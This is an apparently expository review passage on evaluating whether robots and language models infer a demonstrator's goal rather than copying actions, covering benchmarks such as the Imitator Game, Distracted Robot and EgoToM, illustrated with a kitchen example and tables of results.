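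The robot experiment covered only four tasks: sorting blocks into bowls of matching colour; putting fruit in a bowl and then utensils upright in a pot; putting utensils in a cup and then cans in a recycling box; and stacking blocks in rainbow order. Each demonstration lasted two to four minutes. The new scenes had different objects, different layouts and added clutter.

The system inferred the right program for three of the four tasks, whether it saw one demonstration or three. Its success rate in new scenes was 42% after one demonstration and 57% after three (10% without the rationality score). A plan counted as a success if it would achieve the goal in a reconstruction of the scene. When the real arm carried out the plans, it sometimes missed or dropped objects, which caused further failures.

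The gap between 57% and 10% overstates the advantage over a language model. Zandonati and colleagues found that their language-model baseline improved when they removed the detailed scene description from its prompt. They think the extra detail led it to write programs that were too specific to the demonstration. After three demonstrations, the reported advantage over baselines of this kind is still large, at 28 percentage points. But with four tasks, one more or one fewer correct program would change the share from 75% to 100% or 50%.

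The clutter tests whether the system can ignore irrelevant objects in a new scene. That is easier than deciding whether an object the demonstrator moved was irrelevant. The robot results don't separate out cases of that kind, or cases where the target was never touched.

### Language models as judges

Rational Inverse Reasoning uses a language model to propose goals and a planner to judge them. The method would be much simpler if the language model could do both. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models judge goals. They gave the models a list of candidate goals and some of an agent's actions, without any examples or further training.

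Gusmão and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B on four planning domains. Blocks World, which involves stacking blocks, had about 20 candidate goals per problem. Driverlog (deliveries) and Dock-Worker Robots (moving containers) each had about seven, and Campus, the simplest, had two. They compared the models with a method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. That method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that have appeared so far.

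Each method could return several goals if they tied for first place, and its answer counted as correct if the true goal was among them. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of goals returned in brackets.

| Method | 10% of actions seen | 30% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% (1.3) | 59% (1.2) | 99% (1.2) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% (4.9) | 69% (3.5) | 97% (1.3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% (4.6) | 37% (2.0) | 79% (1.3) |
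| GPT-4o | 44% (4.1) | 32% (2.2) | 45% (1.8) |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% (0.1) | 7% (0.1) | 25% (0.3) |

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 47% to 37% when it was given more of the actions, because it narrowed the candidates too quickly. In one Blocks World problem, it correctly reduced the candidates to four with 30% of the actions visible, then settled on a wrong one. If four goals fit the evidence equally well, picking one will be wrong three times out of four, so an observer should keep all four and wait for more evidence.

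GPT-4o's accuracy was almost the same with all of the actions as with 10% of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relies on prior knowledge of the domain and fails to use the evidence. This is probably a slight overstatement, because GPT-4o also cut its answers from 4.1 goals to 1.8. If it had dropped goals at random, its accuracy should have fallen to about 19%. It stayed at 45%, so the model was probably making some use of the actions, although much less than the landmark method. As a next step, Gusmão and colleagues suggest a version of the test with meaningless names for objects and actions, which would show more directly how much the models depend on prior knowledge.

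The test format may also have hurt some models. They had to give their scores before explaining them, which left little room to work out the answer. GPT-OSS-20B produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem and GPT-5.4 only about 1,200, so some of the difference between them may come from how much reasoning each did. The prompt also left out that there could be gaps between the observed actions. Qwen 3.5-9B sometimes labeled a sequence impossible for that reason, and often gave no answer at all.

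GPT-OSS-20B nearly matched the landmark method when it saw every action, so these results don't show that language models can't judge goals. But they are a good reason to check a model's top explanation against something else, especially early in a demonstration.

### What prior knowledge contributes

A language model mainly helps by making the search manageable. Its training text describes many kitchens, so it will generate "mug on coaster" long before "mug exactly 14 centimetres from the tin". It can also generate general rules, which are the best way to include an object that nobody touched in the goal.

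The same knowledge can lead the model to name an object's usual purpose instead of its purpose in the demonstration. Suppose someone pushes a fork, handle first, into a plant pot to hold up a seedling. The model might suggest "cutlery in the drawer" because forks are usually kept there, but the system's check would reject that program because the fork isn't in a drawer. "Utensils upright in a pot" would pass the check because it is true at the end of the demonstration, and it also describes a familiar way to store cutlery. If the model never suggests "support the seedling", scoring can't select that goal, and the robot may put forks in plant pots in the next kitchen.

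More proposals help only if the right goal has a reasonable chance of appearing. With five proposals in each of three rounds, a goal that appears in 5% of independent proposals has a 54% chance of coming up at least once, and one that appears in 1% has a 14% chance. Feedback from the planner can improve these odds by showing the model what its earlier programs failed to explain. This feedback can't help much when the usual purpose fits the demonstration well, because there are then few mismatches to report.

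Block Words provides some evidence that text is an imperfect guide to what people expect of each other. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used word frequencies in written English as the prior, their model matched people's guesses poorly. It did best when they flattened the frequencies so that a word 10,000 times as common as another was only about ten times as likely to be the goal. People seem to have understood that someone playing a word game may well choose an uncommon word.

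The robot tasks don't test this weakness very hard, because a language model would predict that fruit goes in the bowl and utensils go in the pot even without a demonstration. If the demonstrator had put the fruit in the pot and the utensils in the bowl, inferring the goal would have required the model to follow the demonstration over its prior associations.

In that case the demonstration would at least contradict the usual arrangement, and the check would reject that arrangement as the goal. In the original kitchen, a language model would probably suggest "mug on coaster" and leave out the tin, which is correct for this demonstrator. But it would suggest the same goal for a demonstrator who had left the mug on the coaster by chance, and the planner's scores would not rule that goal out.

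## Testing whether a system inferred the goal

A good test of goal inference changes the scene so that copying the demonstrator and achieving her goal require different behaviour. Psychologists did this by swapping the toys in front of an infant, or by having an adult fail so that there was no result to copy. With a robot, the tester can move one object at a time.

### Four test kitchens

Suppose a robot has watched the original demonstration, in which the demonstrator puts the cracker box on the shelf and the bowl on the stove. The tester then tries the robot in four kitchens that each differ from the original in one way. In the box kitchen, the cracker box is at the far end of the counter, where it doesn't block the way to the stove. In the mug kitchen, the mug is on the draining board. In the tin kitchen, the sugar tin is on the windowsill. In the bowl kitchen, the bowl starts in the sink.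 The box still blocks the way in the last three.

| Test kitchen | Action copier | End-state copier | Goal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box out of the way | box to shelf, bowl to stove | box to shelf, bowl to stove | bowl to stove |
| Mug off its coaster | box to shelf, bowl to stove | box to shelf, bowl to stove, mug to coaster | clears the box, bowl to stove, mug to coaster |
| Tin moved | box to shelf, bowl to stove | box to shelf, bowl to stove, tin to its old place | clears the box, bowl to stove |
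| Bowl elsewhere | box to shelf, bowl to stove | box to shelf, bowl to stove | clears the box, bowl to stove |

In the box kitchen, both copiers make a pointless trip to the shelf, so the test reveals them but can't distinguish between them. The mug kitchen reveals the action copier, and the tin kitchen reveals the end-state copier. In the bowl kitchen, all three systems get the bowl onto the stove. Only a cruder action copier would fail there, because it replays hand movements and reaches for the spot on the table where the bowl used to be. The LIBERO-PRO and RageVLA results showed that real policies do fail this way. But passing the bowl kitchen test doesn't show how a robot interpreted the box, the mug or the tin.

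The tester also needs to record everything the robot moves, because the end-state copier achieves the goal in all four kitchens and success rate alone wouldn't distinguish it from the goal reader. Alternatively, the tester can make the needless moves impossible, for example by filling the shelf in the box kitchen. A robot that has to put the box there then can't finish, but the goal reader can, because it never needs the shelf.

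For the mug kitchen, the tester also has to add a clue to the demonstration, such as three other mugs that the demonstrator puts on coasters. Without such a clue, a robot that fetches the mug may be relying only on its prior.

### Two demonstrations and one test kitchen

The tester can also keep the test kitchen fixed and change the demonstration. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from examples without retraining, describes this as the initial test. The robot's behaviour should change appropriately when the evidence about the task changes but the conditions for carrying it out stay the same.

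For the cracker box, the tester could film the demonstrator twice, each time putting the box on the shelf and the bowl on the stove, so that the final arrangement is the same. In one film, the box blocks her way and the shelf is the only free spot, so by the earlier calculation the move is no evidence that she wanted the box on the shelf. In the other, the box is never in her way, and the same calculation makes the move strong evidence that she wanted it there.

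The robot then works in the box kitchen. A goal reader should leave the box alone if it saw the film with the blocked path and shelve it if it saw the other film. Both copiers shelve the box whichever film they saw, because the moves and the final arrangement are the same. The lamp study used the same design, varying whether the adult's hands were free or occupied.

This design also detects a robot that relies on what people usually want. Such a robot might leave the box alone in the test kitchen after both films. This would look like good inference after the film with the blocked path, but it would be wrong after the other film.

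### Early benchmarks

*MAGICAL* (2020) is an early benchmark that tests imitation policies on changed scenes. The policies learn from demonstrations in one scene, where a simulated robot pushes coloured shapes around a flat surface. The tester then changes features such as the shapes' colours or positions. The policies overfitted to the demonstration scene. Standard remedies for overfitting helped with small changes in appearance, but not with scenes that required substantially different behaviour. The policies are now six years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

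*Watch-And-Help* (2020) separates inferring a goal from acting on it. A system watches one demonstration of a household task by a simulated person and infers the goal as a set of predicates. It then helps that person do the same task in a different home. Because the system outputs the predicates, a tester can check them before it starts helping.

Having the system help a person with the task is a useful test because mistakes about the goal waste time even when the task gets done. But the person keeps working throughout, so the pair may well succeed even if the system does nothing. The tester therefore has to compare how quickly the pair finishes with how quickly the person would have finished alone.

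### The Imitator Game

The Imitator Game, released in August 2026, applies the changed-scene rule on a much larger scale, with more than 50 tasks set in places such as homes, restaurants and laboratories. The robot isn't told how much its scene differs from the one in the video. The difference grows over the four levels, from a matching scene to one with a different kind of object that can serve the same purpose.

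Zhou and colleagues tested nine models in simulation, some in several versions, and four of the models on real two-armed robots. They used five tasks from the training set and five new ones. On the new tasks, they tested models both with no further training and after ten robot demonstrations per task. The table shows success rates by level, averaged over models and three training set sizes. People judged success on the real robots, and a program checked it in simulation.

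| Setting | Matching scene | New layout | Same kind of object | Different kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots, training tasks | 54% | 55% | 54% | 39% |
| Real robots, new tasks, ten demonstrations | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |
| Real robots, new tasks, no further training | 21% | 21% | 17% | 22% |
| Simulation, training tasks | 62% | 57% | 48% | 63% |
| Simulation, new tasks, ten demonstrations | 58% | 55% | 37% | 54% |
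| Simulation, new tasks, no further training | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

The benchmark's main finding, the collapse at the fourth level, comes from the first two rows. In the second row, one model, XSkill, accounts for about two thirds of the fall between the third and fourth levels. Its success rate dropped from 56% to 29%, while ACT, which also watches the video, stayed at 33%.

In simulation, the third level was usually the hardest. Zhou and colleagues say this is because they had also changed which arm does the job at that level, and because a robot could often handle the simulated substitutes at the fourth level much as it had handled objects in training.

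They conclude that using a different kind of object for the same purpose is the decisive barrier to imitating a person's intent. The third row of the table makes this doubtful. Without further training, the real robots did as well with a different kind of object as in a matching scene. Ten demonstrations then raised success by about 21 percentage points at each of the first three levels, but by only 7 at the fourth. The robots may have had trouble learning to handle the new object, whether or not they had inferred its purpose.

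The training also makes the first two rows weak evidence of goal inference. Each training task had 50 robot demonstrations at every level, and the benchmark uses only one substitution per task and level. A robot tested with a tap instead of a teapot had therefore already trained on examples of what to do with the tap. The tester varied the objects' positions, but the robot didn't have to work out the substitution from the video.

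A better test is to give the system new tasks without further training, and success rates on those are low. The 13% maximum in Zhou and colleagues' summary is for simulation, where VQ-BeT scored highest. On real robots, XSkill reached 29%.

Even these failures may have little to do with inferring goals. Four of the nine models take written instructions instead of video, so the benchmark gives them a human-checked description of the video that includes the demonstrator's intent. π0.5 was the only one of these four tested on real robots. Although it was given the goal in words, it succeeded on about 4% of new tasks without further training. The robots' arms often jittered, and their grippers closed too early or not at all. The three models that were given the video did much better.

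Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the models use the demonstration at all. They left the simulated scene unchanged but showed the robot a video of a different task, such as grinding food instead of stirring. The table shows how often each model still completed the original task.

| Model | Correct video | Video of a similar task | Video of an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 81% | 31% | 30% |
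| XSkill | 79% | 31% | – |
| π0.5 | 73% | 15% | – |
| Diffusion Policy | 67% | 3% | 0% |

All four models clearly depend on the demonstration, but ACT still completed the original task in 30% of trials after an unrelated video. The objects in front of it must sometimes have been enough to prompt the right behaviour. A tester who ran only the correct videos would have credited such successes to imitation.

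The drop in the other scores is also hard to interpret, because a robot will fail the original task whether it tries to do what the new video shows or the video confuses it. Recording what the robot attempted would distinguish these two cases.

The Imitator Game doesn't test the hardest parts of the kitchen example, because none of its levels is defined by an untouched target or by an irrelevant object that the demonstrator moved. Its second level is closest to the bowl kitchen.

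### Failing because of clutter

Irrelevant objects can also make a robot fail even when it is told the goal. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) tested five policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as one to put a spoon or a carrot somewhere. In a realistic simulator, they placed 1 to 12 irrelevant objects around the target. They removed objects that would have made the instruction ambiguous and rejected scenes in which the robot couldn't grasp the target or more than half of it was hidden, which left 6,000 cluttered scenes.

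The table shows the three policies they tested on all six tasks. A collision is any contact with an irrelevant object.

| Policy | Success, original scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Success without a collision | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74% | 48% | 10% | 87% |
| π0 | 71% | 47% | 9% | 84% |
| SpatialVLA | 59% | 24% | 8% | 68% |

The three policies often failed in different scenes. At least one succeeded in about 67% of the cluttered scenes, but no single policy succeeded in more than 48%. Many of the failures therefore came from a particular policy's weaknesses rather than from impossible scenes.

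Failures of perception can look like misread goals. One robot picked up a screwdriver when its instruction named a spoon, and another took a can of spam instead of a can of 7UP. Both had been given the correct goal but failed to match the words to the right object. Other robots reached the right object but failed to grasp it, or failed after picking it up. A robot that misread the goal in the kitchen might instead recognise the cracker box, pick it up cleanly and put it on the shelf, even though the goal didn't require moving it.

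Clutter also affected a real robot arm. Rasouli and colleagues trained π0 on examples without irrelevant objects, then tested it with up to 16 of them. It sometimes confused the target with an irrelevant object even when only one was present. Adding cluttered examples to the training raised its success rate from 47% to 65%. Since the instruction stated the goal, the robot presumably got better at finding and reaching the target rather than at inferring the goal.

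A tester can separate failures to infer the goal from failures to carry it out by also running the same robot in the same cluttered kitchen with the goal stated in words. Suppose the robot succeeds in 60% of trials when told the goal and 36% when it has to infer the goal from a demonstration. If it handles objects equally well in both cases and never succeeds with the wrong goal, it must have inferred the goal correctly in 36 / 60 = 60% of the demonstration trials, which is much higher than its 36% success rate.

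Clutter in a demonstration also makes the goal harder to infer, but Rasouli and colleagues' test can't measure this because their robots don't watch a demonstration.

### What each measure rewards

A tester who can read the inferred goal can compare it directly with the true one. The table makes this comparison for four possible inferred goals in the original kitchen, where the true goal is "bowl on stove and mug on coaster". The last two columns show what a robot pursuing each inferred goal would do in the four test kitchens if it carried out every plan perfectly.

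| Inferred goal | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match | Test kitchens where it reaches the true goal | Needless moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl and mug | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 4 | 0 |
| Bowl only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | no | 3 | 0 |
| Bowl and box | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | 3 | 1 |
| Bowl, mug, box and tin | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | no | 4 | 2 |

F1 gives the same score to a robot that overlooks the mug and one that copies the whole final arrangement. Precision and recall distinguish the two, so a tester should report them separately. Exact match gives no credit to any of the three wrong answers. It suits tasks where one missing condition ruins the result, but it doesn't show what went wrong. In the mock-kitchen experiment, motion reasoning had an F1 score of 0.88 but got 47% of goals exactly right.

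All of these measures require the tester to know the true goal and write it in the same form as the system's answer. This is harder when goals are general rules. "Every mug on a coaster" and "this mug on its coaster" are different goals, but they lead to the same behaviour in a kitchen with one mug. Testing the robot in a kitchen with two mugs would show which goal it had inferred.

Testing for success in a new scene avoids this problem because the tester only has to check the result. For example, The Imitator Game's automatic check for pouring from a kettle sets a minimum amount of simulated liquid in the cup and a maximum amount spilled. But a robot that also rearranged the rest of the table would pass this check. In their survey of robot learning, Huang and colleagues mention a related case, where a robot puts an object in the right place but doesn't grasp it by the handle as required.

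The robot's success also depends on how well it handles objects, as the clutter results show. One remedy is to score the robot's plan in a reconstruction of the scene, as Zandonati and colleagues did.

People can judge features that are hard to put into a formula. In the Imitator Game, volunteers watched the demonstration beside videos of two robots attempting the task. They judged whether each robot had succeeded, scored its imitation from 0 to 10, and said which they preferred. They didn't know which models they were watching. Their success judgements had a correlation of 0.86 with the automatic check in simulation.

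The imitation score would be less useful for the cracker box. Its top mark is for "perfect imitation", and the scale doesn't specify whether a robot should lose marks for leaving out a needless step. One judge might penalise a robot for ignoring the box, while another might give it full marks. Judges also have to infer the goal from the video, so they could make the same mistake as the robot. A tester could avoid this by asking the demonstrator, before filming, what her goal is and telling the judges.

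### What multiple choice hides

Multiple choice is easy to score, but it gives the system a short list of goals that includes the right one. The system doesn't have to generate the goal itself, which is often the hardest part.

*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested models both ways on the same recordings. The 3,477 recordings came from 348 people who wore camera glasses and acted out short scripts. In one script, the wearer puts an object in a recycling bin and has another item in front of her. Her goal is to find out whether she can recycle that item too. The goals are requests that a digital assistant in the glasses could carry out, and the scripts provide the correct goal for each recording.

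Each multiple-choice question had the right goal and three wrong ones from elsewhere in the dataset. In this benchmark, "distractors" means these wrong answers, not objects in the scene. On a subset of 584 questions, people were right 93% of the time and the best model 84% when the wrong answers were similar to the right one. When the wrong answers were dissimilar, people were right 97% of the time and the best model 91%.

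The models then had to write the goal themselves. A language model scored each answer 1 if it was very relevant, 0.5 if borderline and 0 if irrelevant. The table shows some of the results on the full dataset.

| Model | Multiple choice | Average score for written goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 88% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 72% | 0.25 |
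| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 43% | 0.32 |

Veerabadran and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as producing relevant goals 55% of the time. But that figure is an average, and it could also come from 10% very relevant answers and 90% borderline ones. It also can't be compared with the 93% for people, because that is a multiple-choice score.

The two tests also rank the models differently. The smaller Qwen model scored far higher than Llama on multiple choice but lower when the models had to write the goal themselves. An assistant has no list of answers to pick from, so someone who chose between these two models by their multiple-choice scores would pick the wrong one for that use.

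Lucky guesses explain little of the gap. If GPT-4.1 answered a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and picked at random from four options on the rest, its score would be k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 88% gives k ≈ 0.84, well above 0.55. Most of the gap must therefore come from seeing the options. A model that wouldn't generate recycling as an explanation may select it as the best one when it is listed.

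Written answers are harder to judge, but when Veerabadran and colleagues gave an automatic judge the correct goal and the cues from the script, it agreed with people's comparisons of two answers 76.8% of the time. People agreed with each other 75.2% of the time. The judge's method was also better than matching each written answer to the closest multiple-choice option and marking that option, which lowered agreement with people to 67.8%. Matching a written answer to a fixed option evidently loses information.

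Multiple-choice scores also depend on which wrong answers are offered. Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) wrote questions for *EgoToM* about the goals, beliefs and next actions of people in first-person videos. With enough context, most models chose the right goal from three options more than 80% of the time, and people were right nearly 90% of the time. The best models were right about half the time on beliefs and next actions, while people were right 70% of the time on beliefs and 77% on next actions.

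These questions had four options, so chance was 25% instead of 33%, but that accounts for only part of the drop. The wrong goals could be quite different from the true one, whereas the wrong beliefs and actions all had to fit the true goal, so choosing between them required attention to what had just happened in the video. A goal question could be made harder in a similar way. In the kitchen, "bowl on stove" is easy to pick over "wash the dishes" and "lay the table", but much harder to pick over "bowl on stove and mug on coaster" and "bowl on stove and box on shelf".

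Li and colleagues also found that the video was often unnecessary. They asked two language models each question three times without the video, reordering the options each time, and removed any question that either model always got right. They started with questions from about 6,400 clips and ended with roughly 1,700 questions about goals. Random guessing by two models would have eliminated only about 7% of three-option questions. Without this check, a model could score well on a benchmark just by picking what people usually do.

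The human scores in EgoToM come from four people, so they are rough estimates. The models tested in both benchmarks are old, and newer ones may well do better. In the more recent EgoIntent test, where models write their own answers, the best model still scored well below people. None of the three benchmarks combines a moved obstacle with an untouched target, as the kitchen scene does. A short answer such as "heat the soup" can also be correct without mentioning either.

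### Errors to look for

The remedy for a low score depends on which error caused it. In the kitchen, each error has different observable effects.

| Error | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| Replays the demonstrator's movements | Reaches for the old position of the bowl and fails whenever an object has moved |
| Treats an enabling step as part of the goal | Shelves a box that is not in the way; precision falls but recall does not |
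| Copies the whole final arrangement | Puts back the tin as well; precision falls and needless moves increase with the number of objects |
| Leaves out an untouched target | Leaves the mug on the draining board despite a clue; recall falls but precision does not |
| Relies on what people usually want | Behaves the same after two films that point to different goals; does worst with unusual demonstrators |
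| Lets the scene determine the task | Completes the original task after watching the wrong video |
| Can't think of the right goal | Does well on multiple choice but badly when it has to write the goal |
| Can't find or handle the objects | Still fails when it has the goal in words |

A robot that always ignores every object except the last one the demonstrator moved would do the right thing in the box kitchen without inferring the goal, because it would leave the box alone and put the bowl on the stove. To detect this, the test must include some demonstrators who want the box on the shelf, just as the obstacle's new position was part of the goal in half of the mock-kitchen tasks.

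The same applies to the mug. If every untouched object in a test belongs to the goal, a robot can get full recall by including them all. The test therefore also needs untouched objects that are irrelevant to the goal, like the tin, and each demonstration needs a clue that lets an observer tell the two kinds apart.
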